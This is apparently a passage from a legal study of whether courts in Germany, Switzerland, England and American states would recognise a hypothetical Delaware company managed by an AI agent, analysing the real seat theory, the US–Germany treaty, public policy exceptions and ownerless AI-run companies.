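The developer's office is a weaker candidate for the seat, because the developer built the model but does not decide which refrigerators Larkspur buys. Treating that office as the seat would also give thousands of unrelated companies the same seat, probably in California. The answer might be different if the developer also operated the agent for Larkspur and regularly corrected the agent's decisions.

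The case for the owner's office is stronger. Larkspur Holdings can replace the agent, and a court looking for human responsibility would naturally look there. But owning a company is not the same as managing it. The Hamburg court gave no weight to where the company's shares were sold, because selling shares is not an act of management. A parent that sets goals once a year resembles the board that met on the Isle of Man. However, an AIC's member also handles its lawsuits and most of its official filings. The more of this work Larkspur Holdings does, the stronger the argument that the seat is in Delaware.

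The place of business fits the theory's purpose best, since the employees, the neighbors and many of the creditors are there. The usual objection is that a seat is a place of administration, so a company with its head office in Vienna and its factory in Leipzig has its seat in Vienna. But that objection depends on the company having a head office. Larkspur's agent would send its instructions straight to the people who unload the trucks, pay the suppliers and hire the staff, so a decision might first become an act of management in the warehouse. If all those people worked in Leipzig, a German court could reasonably place the seat there.

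### When there is no single seat

German law also takes account of the other country's conflict rules, so the court would not have to rank all the candidates. The BGH's *III ZR 358/03* (2004) concerned a Panamanian company managed from the Netherlands. Dutch law applied the law of the place of formation, so a German court would apply Panamanian law too. Ireland, Sweden and the American states also follow the incorporation theory. A German court would therefore apply Delaware law whether Larkspur's seat were at the servers, the developer's office or the owner's office. This means the dispute is mainly about whether the seat is in Germany.

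That could still be hard to answer. If Larkspur had equal warehouses in Leipzig, Vienna and Warsaw, and one agent ran all three at once, its decisions would take effect in three countries. Human managers also work across borders, but a court can usually identify the office where they do most of their work. Software may have no such office, in which case more evidence from the parties would not help the court find one.

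Courts have a presumption for cases where a company's seat is unclear, but they have not applied it consistently. OLG Hamburg presumed that the seat is in the state under whose law the company is visibly organized, unless someone proves otherwise. Under that presumption, Larkspur would remain a Delaware company. The Munich court instead applied German law because the company had not shown that its seat was in Britain. The evidence may explain the difference, since the Munich company's opponent had named a specific city and the company's own documents pointed to a mail service. But for an AI-managed company, which approach the court takes could decide the case.

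The Hamburg presumption is easier to defend where management really has no location, because a court then has no more reason to choose Leipzig than Vienna. But it would also let founders keep the law of their choice by spreading the company's management so widely that nobody could locate it, and the real seat theory is supposed to deny them that freedom.

### From partnership to personal liability

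German courts once held that a foreign company with its seat in Germany had no legal capacity unless it reincorporated under German law, so it could not even sue to recover a loan. Baelz and Baldwin called that result absurd.

The BGH softened the rule on July 1, 2002. A Jersey company had sued to enforce a guarantee, and a Munich court had dismissed the claim because the company might be managed from Germany or Portugal. The BGH allowed the company to sue as a German partnership. German law has two suitable forms, the civil law partnership and the general commercial partnership, and neither requires registration. The company could therefore keep its contracts and its access to the courts, but its owners, as partners, lost their limited liability.

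The BGH confirmed this modified theory in *Trabrennbahn* ("harness racing track", II ZR 158/06, 2008). A Swiss stock corporation sued for rent and the return of land. The defendant argued that the corporation was really managed from Germany and had no capacity to sue. The BGH assumed that the seat was in Germany, let the corporation sue as a partnership, and dismissed its claim on other grounds. The court held that the similarity of Swiss law to the law of EU countries did not justify an exception, because judges would then have to assess every other country's law in the same way. It also declined to abandon the theory while the government was considering a 2007 draft law that would have replaced it. Germany has still not enacted a general replacement.

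Brexit brought many more companies under the rule. The EU's highest court had required Germany to recognize companies formed in other EU countries, wherever their managers worked, and Germans had set up many British companies relying on this. The BGH's *II ZB 25/17* (2021) held that British companies could no longer claim that protection. The Munich court then treated the cosmetics retailer, which had one shareholder, as that shareholder's own business, because a partnership needs at least two partners. It rejected the application on the ground that the company no longer existed as a legal person. The lower court had decided the case on its merits, according to EAPIL's *Brexit Means Brexit* (2021), a commentary from an association of conflict-of-laws scholars.

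The BGH's *II ZR 202/25* (2026) shows what this can mean for an owner. In 2018 a Berlin court had ruled against a British company and its sole shareholder, who later owed about €21,000 in costs. The winner then obtained permission to enforce the company's part of the judgment against the shareholder as its legal successor. The BGH upheld this in July 2026. All the company's assets had passed to the shareholder by operation of law, along with unlimited liability for its debts. (The judgment is inconsistent about the date, giving both February 1, 2020 and the end of the Brexit transition period that December.)

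The shareholder had asked the court to treat the company as a UG, a German limited liability company that needs only €1 of capital. In *German Federal Supreme Court decides on German Based “British” limited companies’ future*, Kuru had recommended the same solution as fairer to owners. The BGH rejected it, finding no sign that the legislature had intended such a conversion. It also held that owners had had enough time to reorganize. German tax courts, however, still treat such a company as a corporation.

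If no treaty applied and Larkspur AIC's seat were in Leipzig, its only member, Larkspur Holdings, would be in the British shareholder's position. Larkspur Holdings would own the warehouse and owe the debts, and an injured truck driver could sue it directly. The two people behind Larkspur Holdings would still have some protection, because it is a separate company. But if they moved to Leipzig and ran it from there, a court would treat it as a partnership between them, and they would lose that protection.

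The AI agent would also lose its office, because a German partnership's members are its legal representatives. The contracts the agent had already made would probably remain valid. In the Hamburg case, the company's directors had no formal position under German law, but the court treated them as people the company had authorized to act. A German court could not treat software as an authorized person in quite the same way, but it could treat the agent's messages as Larkspur Holdings' own. Under the modified theory, the owner would therefore be responsible for the AI's decisions, but the AI could still make them.

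### A company with nobody to hold liable

This solution works only if the company has an owner. An ownerless company managed from Germany has no partners to form a partnership and no sole shareholder to take on its debts. The injured driver could still claim against the company's assets, but nobody would bear the personal liability that normally compensates for the loss of company status.

A court could return to the older rule and hold that the company did not exist in Germany. The warehouse sale would then have had no buyer, and the seller might still own the building after receiving the full price. The court could try to hold someone else responsible, such as the founder or a local agent who signed the contract, but the British cases do not support this because they impose liability on current owners.

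German debate about companies without members offers some guidance. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, traces the debate to a 1915 article by Max Hachenburg, who thought a GmbH might survive indefinitely after losing its last member. The prevailing view allows only a transitional period before dissolution. One objection to permanent existence is that the company would have no body able to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues think this objection loses much of its force when an autonomous system can make them. Another objection, that such a company would evade the law of foundations, becomes stronger, because no one has to supervise an ownerless company the way public authorities supervise most foundations.

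A German court could borrow the transitional approach and treat the ownerless company as existing until its creditors are paid and the warehouse is sold, appointing somebody to do that work. This would be more sensible than declaring that the company had never existed, but no German court appears to have done it for a foreign company run by software.

### The American treaty

In Germany, American companies are in a much better position than British or Swiss ones. The *Germany Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation Treaty* (1954), which took effect in July 1956, requires the United States and Germany to recognize the legal status of companies formed under each other's law. German courts read this clause, Article XXV(5), as replacing the real seat theory with the incorporation theory for American companies.

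The treaty protects a company's shareholders as well as its legal existence. In the BGH's *II ZR 389/02* (2004), a client had entrusted shares to a Delaware corporation and later tried to recover them from one of its shareholders. The appeals court found that the corporation's real seat was in Germany, classified it as a partnership and held the shareholder liable. The BGH reversed because the treaty made Delaware law applicable, and under American law a shareholder does not normally owe the corporation's debts.

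Some courts and scholars would deny this protection to a company with no "genuine link" to the United States, meaning no real connection beyond its formation there. They are concerned about letterbox companies, which are formed in America only to avoid German rules and are active only in Germany. The BGH did not decide whether a genuine link is required, because the Delaware corporation would have met the requirement anyway by keeping the client's shares in an American account. The link does not have to be with the state of formation, so a Delaware company can rely on its business in New York.

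BayObLG's *101 Sch 120/21* (2022) shows how little is needed to meet the genuine link requirement. A Delaware LLC wanted to enforce an arbitration award against the sister of its sole director, and she argued that the LLC was only a front for her brother. The Bavarian court recognized the LLC because a New York law firm had advised it for years on financial matters, including a dispute over Argentine bonds. The court also described an earlier BGH case, *GEDIOS*, in which an American telephone line with an answering or forwarding service and a software license agreed in San Francisco were enough. It noted that most scholars reject the requirement altogether.

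Larkspur AIC should pass easily. Besides its ties to Delaware, it would probably license its AI agent from an American company. The treaty's age should not matter much, since the Bavarian court applied it to an LLC, a form that no American state offered in 1954. Delaware law would therefore govern the AIC's existence and its owner's liability. It would also govern the choice of an AI manager, because German courts normally apply one law to a company's capacity, internal organization and owners' liability. Germany's public policy exception could still limit the application of Delaware law.

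The treaty requires Germany to respect only the status that a company has under American law, so the company would lose protection if Delaware dissolved it, and might lose protection when the AIC act expired.

Under the treaty, a Delaware company with an AI manager in Leipzig would keep its liability shield, while a British company with a human manager there would lose it. The treaty would also give a founder who wanted an ownerless company in Germany a reason to try an American LLC first. If the LLC were valid under its home state's law and bought computing services in the United States, the founder could argue that these purchases were a genuine link. That case would be weaker than Larkspur's, because a court might still see the LLC as a letterbox company, and the BGH has not decided how to treat those.

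### Switzerland's different starting point

Swiss law treats foreign companies managed locally more favorably than German law treated the Swiss corporation in *Trabrennbahn*. Under Article 154 of Switzerland's Private International Law Act, the law under which a company is organized governs it if the company has met that law's registration or publication requirements. The place of actual management matters only if the company has not met them. A properly registered Larkspur AIC could therefore run a warehouse in Zurich as a Delaware company, and a Swiss court would not need to locate its AI agent to decide which law governs the company.

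Swiss law adds exceptions for particular risks. Under Article 159, if a foreign company's business is conducted in or from Switzerland, Swiss law governs the liability of the people who act for it. This could help the injured driver if somebody at Larkspur Holdings had overruled the agent's safety warnings. It would help less against an ownerless company, although a local administrator who carried out the AI's instructions might be liable. Article 158 protects people who deal with a foreign company's representative. The company generally cannot rely on a limit to the representative's authority that is unknown in the other party's country, unless the other party knew or should have known of it. An AIC's required disclosures might give a Swiss supplier that knowledge.

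The Swiss approach suits AI managers better than the German one because it uses a public register to determine whether the company exists and leaves the harder factual questions for cases where someone has suffered a loss. Its weakness is that it depends on finding a human who acted.

### Where the theory survives

Germany and Austria are the clearest remaining examples of countries that apply the real seat theory. Austria's Supreme Court held in 2022 that a British company managed from Austria becomes a civil law partnership, or a sole trader's business if it has one owner (OGH, *RS0134015*). Both countries now apply the theory mainly to companies from outside the EU. Germany has also begun to move away from it for partnerships on its own register, according to *Die Neuordnung des internationalen Personengesellschaftsrechts*, a study of a 2021 reform.

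A 2004 list that Doré reproduces also includes Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Spain as countries that applied some form of the theory. The list is no longer reliable, because Belgium switched to the registered office in its 2019 company code and the others differ in how strictly they look for the real seat. Italy's rule would be among the easiest to apply to an AI manager. Italy applies the law of the place of formation unless the company's administration or main business is in Italy, in which case it applies Italian law. If Larkspur's only warehouse were in Milan, an Italian court could apply Italian company law without deciding where the software was.

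## The public policy exception

Under both the incorporation and real seat theories, a court may have to apply foreign company law that the host state objects to. The public policy exception lets the court refuse to apply that law, or to accept the result it would produce, if either offends a fundamental principle of the host state. An official who wanted to refuse recognition to Larkspur AIC would need this exception if the local AI ban did not clearly cover foreign companies. But judges have made the exception hard to invoke and have rarely used it to deny that a foreign company exists.

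### Cardozo's test

The best-known American test comes from a case about a fatal road accident. Employees of the Standard Oil Company of New York negligently ran down and killed Everett Loucks on a Massachusetts highway. His widow and two children lived in New York, so the administrators of his estate sued there under a Massachusetts statute that set damages between $500 and $10,000, depending on how blameworthy the defendant was. Standard Oil argued that the statute was penal and differed too much from New York's wrongful death law.

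Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected both arguments in *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918). Courts do not enforce another state's penal laws, but a law is penal in this sense only if it punishes a wrong to the public, and the Massachusetts damages went to the family. Cardozo also wrote that New York's courts were "not so provincial" as to think another state's solution wrong because it differed from their own. They would refuse to enforce a foreign right only if doing so would violate "some fundamental principle of justice, some prevalent conception of good morals" or a "deep-rooted tradition of the common weal".

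Cardozo also explained that if the host state has a similar statute, the foreign one plainly does not offend its policy, but the lack of a similar statute proves nothing. A state's failure to enact its own AIC law would therefore not count against Larkspur AIC. Cardozo agreed with Taney's statement in *Bank of Augusta* that a state may withhold comity, but denied that judges have the same freedom to act on their own ideas of fairness or convenience.

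*Loucks* is weaker support for Larkspur in one respect, because the accident happened in Massachusetts and New York only had to help the family collect damages that Massachusetts law already allowed. Larkspur AIC would acquire its legal existence in Delaware, but its agent would run a warehouse in the host state every day. A court might accept a foreign rule about past events elsewhere more readily than one about continuing activity in its own state.

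The U.S. Supreme Court set a similarly high bar in *Bond v. Hume* (1917), which concerned whether a court in Texas could enforce a cotton futures contract made in New York, where it was valid. The Court accepted that no state has to enforce a contract that is repugnant to good morals or would disrupt its own law, but said a court should not refuse without a "clear conviction" that such grounds exist. A judge's mere suspicion that the legislature would dislike AICs would not meet that standard.

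Justice Robert Jackson later pointed out, in *Full Faith and Credit*, that Cardozo decided *Loucks* without mentioning the Full Faith and Credit Clause. *Loucks* therefore sets out a rule of state law, and the Constitution may leave a state less room to refuse than Cardozo did.

### The Restatement's narrow wording

Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* is narrower than most courts' practice. Under it, a court should not entertain a foreign cause of action if enforcing it would be contrary to the "strong public policy" of the forum, the state where the court sits. Read literally, the section lets a court reject a claim on this ground but not a defense.

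That distinction would matter to the injured truck driver. If the driver sued Larkspur Holdings, the company would raise Delaware's liability shield as a defense. Section 90 would not help the driver remove that shield, because the driver's own claim does not offend public policy. The section fits better if Larkspur AIC sues a customer for an unpaid bill. Even then, a court that refused to hear the case would not be ruling that the company does not exist, and Larkspur could sue the customer in another state.

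*The Public Policy Exception in Choice of Law* (Symeonides, 2025) traced the narrow wording of section 90 to a misreading of *Loucks*. Other countries treat public policy as a reason not to apply a foreign rule, whichever side relies on that rule. Most American courts have tacitly done the same, and the proposed third Restatement has a more flexible version of the exception. Larkspur's lawyers could still cite section 90, but they would be unwise to depend on it.

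### The English, German and Swiss tests

The leading English case arose from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq's government ordered the state-controlled Iraqi Airways to fly ten of Kuwait Airways' planes to Iraq. Resolution 369, an Iraqi decree that took effect in September, dissolved Kuwait Airways and gave its property to Iraqi Airways. Kuwait Airways sued in London the following January. English courts normally decide who owns property by applying the law of the place where it is located, and under Iraqi law Iraqi Airways now owned the planes.

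In *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002), the House of Lords refused to recognize the transfer because the decree was "a gross breach of established rules of international law" and recognizing it would be manifestly contrary to English public policy. Lord Nicholls called the exception rare and reserved it for results "wholly alien to fundamental requirements of justice". As Dutta explains in *Public policy und die Wirkungen des Völkerrechts im englischen Internationalen Privatrecht*, the claim had no real connection with England. Kuwait Airways sued in London because it could not have had a fair trial in Iraq or then-occupied Kuwait.

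Kuwait Airways won its claim even though the decree had tried to abolish it, so the case is a poor precedent for a host state that wants to deny a company's existence. The case also involved the seizure of a neighboring country's property during a war, and no comparable rule of international law forbids a company from having software as its manager.

Article 6 of the Introductory Act to Germany's Civil Code bars courts from applying a foreign rule if the result would be obviously incompatible with essential principles of German law. OLG Düsseldorf's *IPRspr 2010-7* (2010), a judgment of a regional appeals court, says courts must read this exception narrowly. The result in the particular case has to conflict so seriously with German ideas of justice that it is intolerable. Article 17 of Switzerland's Private International Law Act likewise excludes foreign law if it leads to a result incompatible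 with Swiss public policy.

All these tests require more than a difference between two laws, and they concern the outcome of the case rather than the foreign law in the abstract. Suppose a Delaware company run by an AI sued a customer in Leipzig over an unpaid invoice for refrigerators. The judge could invoke the exception only if making the customer pay would be intolerable. Whether the judge thought Delaware was foolish to allow AI managers would be irrelevant.

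German and Swiss courts also consider how closely a case is connected with their own country, and tolerate more from foreign law when the connection is weak. *Kuwait Airways* shows that an English court may apply the exception without any such connection when the foreign act is grave enough. This factor would seldom protect Larkspur in the host state, where its warehouse, employees and neighbors would all be. It would protect the company better in a third state if it were merely suing a customer who had moved there.

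### Statutes that apply whatever law governs

A legislature can avoid these tests by enacting an overriding mandatory rule, a statute that courts must apply even if foreign law governs the rest of the dispute. For example, if Larkspur and a forklift driver chose Delaware law for their contract, the host state's minimum wage law would still apply to work at the warehouse.

Under the public policy exception, a judge looks at the result foreign law would produce and rejects it only if it is bad enough. With an overriding rule, the judge applies the local statute from the start and need not criticize the foreign law. Section 6 of the Restatement requires American courts to follow their own legislature's directions on which law to apply, subject to the Constitution. If an AI ban expressly covered foreign companies regardless of their home law, a local judge would therefore not have to decide whether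 Delaware's policy was shocking.

Most statutes do not specify their scope, so a court has to decide whether a ban is an overriding rule or part of the state's ordinary company law, which governs only local companies. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court faced that question in 2009 in a case that Peyrot (2009) summarizes in *Arrêt du TF*. The case is perhaps the closest existing parallel to an AI ban.

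Swiss law bans new family entails, which tie property to a family permanently to maintain its members' standard of living. Liechtenstein permits foundations with much the same effect. A foundation in Vaduz, whose beneficiaries all lived in Switzerland when it was created, had an account at a Geneva bank. A director of the bank who was also a beneficiary made unlawful withdrawals. The foundation sued the bank for nearly 3 million Swiss francs, claiming that it had failed to supervise the director. The bank replied that the Swiss ban deprived the foundation of its capacity to sue.

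The court recognized the foundation. It held that the ban was not an overriding rule, partly because Switzerland had let existing entails continue when its Civil Code came into force, so the legislature could hardly have found them intolerable. The court also found that the ban's aims of discouraging idleness and keeping property from being locked up forever were out of date and no longer served a higher Swiss interest.

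A host state could argue that its AI ban is different because it is recent and addresses a current danger. That distinction is fair, but the Swiss reasoning also depended on what the country tolerated at home. If a state lets its own LLCs hand most decisions to software as long as a human signs the papers, it will struggle to show that a foreign company run by software is intolerable. The Swiss case also suggests that this kind of objection tends to come from parties with no interest in the policy itself. The bank did not care about the policy against entails and wanted to avoid paying for a theft. The second buyer of Larkspur's warehouse would have a similar motive.

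Even a clear overriding rule may not affect a company's existence. Florida's law on foreign ownership of land, for example, restricts what some companies may buy without affecting their legal existence. To deny Larkspur AIC legal existence, the legislature would have to declare that the state's courts do not treat such a company as a legal person. None of the four enacted laws clearly does that.

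### Companies chartered to operate elsewhere

The most complete American refusal to recognize a company came from Kansas. Pennsylvania had chartered the New York and California Vineyard Company, later renamed the Land Grant Railway and Trust Company. Its charter let it operate anywhere except Pennsylvania. The company built railroads in Kansas and then sought a court order against the commissioners of Coffey County. In *Land Grant Railway & Trust Co. v. Board of County Commissioners* (1870), Justice Valentine acknowledged that the company had spent millions of dollars to the state's great benefit, but held that it had no legal existence anywhere.

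Valentine reasoned that a company needs a home in the state that creates it, and that Pennsylvania had refused this one a home. Comity did not allow a state to "spawn corporations, and send them forth into other States" when it would not let them trade within its own borders. He objected to Pennsylvania's hypocrisy more than to the company's business. He accepted that if Pennsylvania could not grow grapes, it might charter a company to run vineyards in California and supply wine to Pennsylvanians.

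An Oklahoma court followed similar reasoning in *Myatt v. Ponca City Land and Improvement Co.* (1904). The company was chartered in Kansas to deal in land in Oklahoma, and its charter gave it no power to do business in Kansas. The court held that the corporation had never come into existence.

Other courts were much less strict. In *Merrick v. Van Santvoord* (1866), a plaintiff tried to hold a member of a Connecticut corporation liable for a tort, arguing that the company did all its business in New York. New York's highest court refused, comparing a corporate charter to a ship's flag and writing that the charter is "entitled to recognition abroad until it forfeits recognition at home". North Carolina's supreme court took the same approach in 1917, when it let a New York company sue for possession of the North Carolina land where it planned to mine gold. The court observed that getting a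 charter in one state to do business only in others was too common to question, "whether good or evil".

The Illinois Supreme Court reviewed these cases in *Spivey v. Spivey Building Corporation* (1937). Allan Spivey had formed a Delaware corporation to own one office building in East St. Louis, Illinois. After his death, two young heirs claimed a share of the land, arguing that the company had been "still-born", so his deed had transferred nothing to it. A tenant supported them because it wanted to get out of a 15-year lease. The company had mortgaged the building to several lenders, and the court thought that accepting the heirs' argument would cause confusion that was hard to estimate.

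The Illinois court distinguished *Land Grant* because Spivey's company could have signed every lease and contract from its office in Delaware. By then Kansas had also limited *Land Grant* to companies that their home state had expressly excluded. *Spivey* therefore strongly supports Larkspur AIC against the second buyer, whose argument is almost the same as the heirs'. Delaware's draft would not exclude the AIC from Delaware and, if anything, would tie it closely to the Delaware market, at least during the trial.

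But *Spivey* also gives the host state an argument. The court dismissed *Myatt* partly because nobody could have formed an Oklahoma corporation for the business in that case, whereas Illinois would have chartered a company to own an office building. A host state could say that it would never charter an AI-managed company. Larkspur can answer that the court was discussing what a company does. Any state would charter a company to store and resell restaurant equipment, and the host state objects to who makes Larkspur's decisions.

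The treatment of offshore companies makes *Land Grant* look even more isolated. The British Virgin Islands' 1984 statute prohibited international business companies from doing business with residents of the islands, yet courts and banks around the world dealt with these companies every day. If other courts had adopted the rule in *Land Grant*, many of them would never have legally existed.

### A foundation for hidden money

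The Düsseldorf judgment is a rare modern example of a court using public policy against a foreign legal person. A German businessman set up a Liechtenstein foundation in 1992 and put millions of untaxed Deutschmarks into it. He could use the foundation's money as if it were his own. After he died, the foundation paid DM 250,000 each to the children of a friend, and his son and heir sued to recover the money.

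OLG Düsseldorf ruled for the son. It first held that Liechtenstein law, the foundation's home law, would itself disregard the foundation because the founder had abused it. As an alternative ground for the same result, the court refused to recognize the foundation under the public policy exception in Article 6 because the foundation's main purpose was tax evasion.

The court also had to address a 1979 BGH decision that an intention to evade taxes does not usually justify denying a company's existence. German law has more precise sanctions for tax evasion, such as penalties, which courts can adapt to each case. The same reasoning would favor Larkspur. A host state can fine an AI-managed company, stop its agent from operating the warehouse or order the company to appoint a human, and any of these would enforce a ban on AI managers better than refusing to recognize the company.

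The Düsseldorf case was exceptional because the foundation in it existed to hide money. An AIC has little in common with that foundation, since its name states that AI manages it. Brackley Storage, whose owners hired an accountant to sign whatever the AI agent decided, is somewhat closer. If the owners set up Brackley mainly to hide a violation of the host state's ban, a court would have better grounds to disregard the company, but the court would still have to explain why punishing the owners was not enough.

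### The temple and its human representative

In *Bumper Development*, the 1991 case about the statue of Shiva, the English court saw no offense to public policy in letting a temple sue for property that Indian law gave it. Lord Justice Purchas recognized that the temple was a strange claimant. English law gives legal personality to corporations and similar groups of individuals, and it requires "an essentially animate content" in a legal person. The temple was, on one view, "little more than a pile of stones".

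The decision weakens the argument that a court must reject an entity because domestic law has no equivalent. An AIC is much closer to an English company than the temple was. It has an owner, a registered name and a duty to keep enough capital. If an English court can accept a ruined temple as a claimant, it could object to Larkspur only because an AI manages it.

English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, which the parties prove through expert witnesses. Under *Bumper Development*, a judge may choose between experts who disagree, but may not reject uncontradicted expert evidence unless it is patently absurd. If an expert testified that Delaware law made Larkspur AIC a legal person and nobody contradicted this, an English judge would have to accept it and could then consider only whether public policy required a different result.

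### Recognition for some purposes only

A court does not have to accept or reject a foreign status completely. Dalip Singh Bir died in California in 1945 without a will, leaving about $1,450. Two women in India, Harnam Kaur and Jiwi, had married him in Punjab more than 50 years earlier, when the law there allowed a man to have two wives. The trial court held that California's public policy allowed it to recognize only the first wife, and asked for evidence of which marriage came first.

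The appeals court reversed that ruling and divided the money equally. In *Estate of Bir* (1948), Presiding Justice Adams wrote that the policy against polygamy would apply only if Bir had tried to live with both wives in California, and that dividing an inheritance between them did not affect it. Adams relied partly on a nineteenth-century Louisiana case in which a white man had married a Black woman in Cuba. Louisiana then prohibited marriages between white and Black people, but its supreme court let the couple's daughter inherit because the prohibition had only a local purpose.

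By analogy, a court could treat what an AI-managed company does separately from what it already owns or owes. Letting software run a warehouse in the host state is like the married life that California would not have allowed, while paying Larkspur for refrigerators it has already delivered is like the inheritance. The court could order the agent to stop managing the warehouse and still let the company collect payment for the refrigerators, repay its lenders and keep title to the building.

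Courts have sometimes refused to separate a status from its effects. In *In re Look Wong* (1915), an immigrant claimed to be the legitimate child of a polygamous marriage that was valid in China. Clemons, a federal judge in Hawaii, held that the general rule of recognizing foreign marriages does not extend to one that contravenes "the spirit and policy of our laws". *Bir* was also an easy case in one way, because only the two wives had a claim to the money and they agreed to share it. But creditors, buyers and employees with competing interests will often contest a company's status.

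Still, a company's existence is easier to separate from the conduct a state dislikes than a marriage is. A litigant can accept that a foreign company exists and challenge only the people who act for it. This happened in the English case *Koza Ltd v Koza Altin* (Flaux, 2022). Koza Altin, a Turkish company, was the only ordinary shareholder of Koza Ltd, an English mining company, and tried to replace Koza Ltd's directors. Koza Ltd's founder did not dispute that Koza Altin existed or that Koza Altin's directors held their posts validly under Turkish law, but he argued that English public policy forbade recognizing their authority because it came from a corrupt court judgment.

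The trial judge did not allow the claim to go ahead, and corruption in the courts is a more serious accusation than the use of software. But the same form of argument would fit an AI ban well. A host state could recognize Larkspur AIC and its ownership of the warehouse but refuse to recognize the AI agent as the company's manager. Larkspur Holdings would then have to act for the company there.

### The case for treating an AI ban as fundamental policy

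A ban on AI managers could be more than a technical rule of company law because it protects the principle that a human must answer for the use of corporate power. Courts can question human managers under oath, disqualify them from running companies or, in serious cases, imprison them. These threats influence managers before anything goes wrong. Courts cannot imprison software, and if they remove it, its owner can replace it with an almost identical copy. A host state could reasonably consider this a gap in the protection of everyone near the warehouse, including people who never dealt with Larkspur.

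Legislators have given reasons that fit this argument. According to The Regulatory Review, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The sponsor of Ohio's bill denied on religious grounds that AI could have inner experience, citing "imago dei", the doctrine that human beings bear God's image. Many people who do not share that belief also think moral responsibility belongs to humans, so a court might find the "prevalent conception of good morals" that Cardozo required. None of the laws or bills The Regulatory Review discusses has an expiration date, which suggests that their supporters regard them as permanent principles.

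The host state could also argue that recognition would defeat its ban, because residents could avoid it by incorporating in Delaware. This argument would be strongest if the company's owners lived in the host state and did all their business there.

### Why the argument probably fails against an AIC

In *Christian Union v. Yount*, a nineteenth-century case that the Kansas and Illinois courts both quoted, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a state's policy toward foreign companies is found in its direct enactments, the general course of its legislation and the settled decisions of its highest court. The four AI bans in force are enactments, but they do not mention who may manage a company, and no state's highest court has interpreted any of them.

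Legislation generally weighs against applying the exception. Nearly every state already lets software form contracts, Utah has a statute for companies that rely partly on code, and ordinary company law does not prevent a human manager from always accepting an AI system's advice. If a state allows AI this much influence over local companies, it is difficult to see how the same influence over a foreign company violates fundamental justice.

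The history of the bans also makes them weak evidence of a considered policy on companies. The Regulatory Review reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri contain the same list of 11 prohibited categories, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The Washington sponsor was responding to a local vote to give a river legal rights. A court would struggle to infer from such a list that the legislature had thought about AI-controlled Delaware companies and considered them intolerable.

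Most American states have not banned AI-controlled companies, but each state sets its own public policy, and a legislature may adopt a fundamental principle that its neighbors reject. The lack of bans elsewhere does undermine any claim that human management is a universally accepted requirement of justice. It also makes the principle hard to describe as a "deep-rooted tradition", because until recently nobody had a reason to legislate about it.

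Larkspur AIC's best reply is that humans would remain responsible for it. Under the Delaware draft, Larkspur Holdings could replace the agent and might have to pay if Larkspur AIC ran short of money. A court could question the two people who own Larkspur Holdings. They would be less involved day to day than ordinary managers, and the liability shield would limit their losses, but many passive investors in ordinary companies are even less involved and have the same protection.

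If a state's law only denies AI personhood, the exception should therefore not justify refusing to recognize an AIC. A statute that expressly prohibited AI management would be better evidence of fundamental policy, but its natural effect would be to remove the agent from management. A court that went further and denied the company's existence would punish its lenders and employees for the owner's choice of manager. The argument for refusal would be stronger if owners proved unable to control these agents in practice, because the reply to it depends on that control.

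### The ownerless company

An ownerless company cannot use Larkspur's best reply, because it has no owner to overrule the AI system or add capital after an accident. If the host state's fundamental principle is that a human must answer for each company, an ownerless company violates it by design.

The lack of an owner does not by itself justify refusing recognition, because courts already recognize legal persons without owners. *Die Stiftung*, a guide by the law firm Marxer & Partner, reports that Liechtenstein had 11,028 foundations at the end of 2019 and that a foundation has beneficiaries but no owners or members. In 2004, the Obergericht Schaffhausen, a Swiss cantonal court, treated a Liechtenstein foundation as a company for conflict-of-laws purposes and applied the law under which its founder had organized it.

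But a Liechtenstein foundation acts through its council, and the temple in *Bumper Development* also relied on human beings. In a judgment published by Indian Kanoon, an Indian court explained that an idol can assert its rights "only by a recognised human agency", such as a temple manager. An ownerless company bound to follow an AI system would have no human decision-maker. No court appears to have recognized a foreign legal person that lacks both an owner and a human decision-maker, so the precedents for recognition do not fully apply.

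The ownerless company might satisfy a court's formal requirements by hiring a local lawyer to bring a lawsuit and an administrator to sign its documents. But the lawyer would take instructions from the AI system, and the administrator would be a nominee, unlike a temple manager, who exercises judgment on the idol's behalf. If the host state's policy requires humans to make the decisions, hiring people to carry them out does not satisfy it.

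Even so, a court would have to consider the result in each case. Suppose the injured truck driver sues the ownerless company, and the company argues that it does not exist under the host state's law. Accepting that argument would leave the driver with no defendant, even though the company has a warehouse that could be sold to cover the damages. Public policy would then favor recognizing the company, at least long enough to pay its victims. The same would be true for unpaid employees or a lender with a mortgage on the warehouse.

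The exception is stronger if the ownerless company asks the host state's courts to help it expand. A court might refuse to order a reluctant landowner to complete a sale to the company, since the owner would keep the land and could return any deposit. This would follow the reasoning in *Bir*, because the court would recognize the company's existing debts and property without assisting the activity the state opposes.

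The home state's own rules might also weaken the company's position. If a small country permits ownerless AI companies on the condition that they do no business there, a host state could revive *Land Grant* and argue that the country is exporting risks it will not accept itself. Courts' long experience with offshore companies suggests that this argument alone would not justify denying the company's existence. But the condition would be good evidence against the company if a judge had to decide whether comity required the host state to accept a business that the home state had barred from operating on its own territory.

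## Constitutional limits on an American state's refusal

A state legislature can set aside the internal affairs doctrine and define its own public policy, but the US Constitution limits what it may do to a company from another state. No clause expressly requires states to recognize each other's companies, so Larkspur AIC would have to rely on general rules about interstate trade, equal treatment, property and respect for other states' judgments. These rules would protect its contracts and any judgments it won better than they would protect its choice of an AI manager.

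### The power to exclude and its decline

A host state's lawyers would like to rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), though little of it is still good law. Virginia required out-of-state insurers, but not its own, to deposit bonds worth $30,000 to $50,000 with its treasurer before selling policies there. Samuel Paul, a Virginia agent for several New York fire insurers, offered to meet every requirement except the deposit. The state refused him a license, he sold a policy anyway, and a court fined him $50.

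Justice Field, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, upheld the conviction. The Constitution entitles the citizens of each state to the privileges of citizens in the others, but Field held that a corporation is not a citizen. Other states recognized it only as a matter of comity, so they could "exclude the foreign corporation entirely" or admit it on whatever terms they chose. The Commerce Clause did not apply either, because Field thought an insurance policy was not commerce. He feared that without the power to exclude, a state could not insist that company officers be "held to a strict accountability". A state that bans AI managers could give nearly the same reason today.

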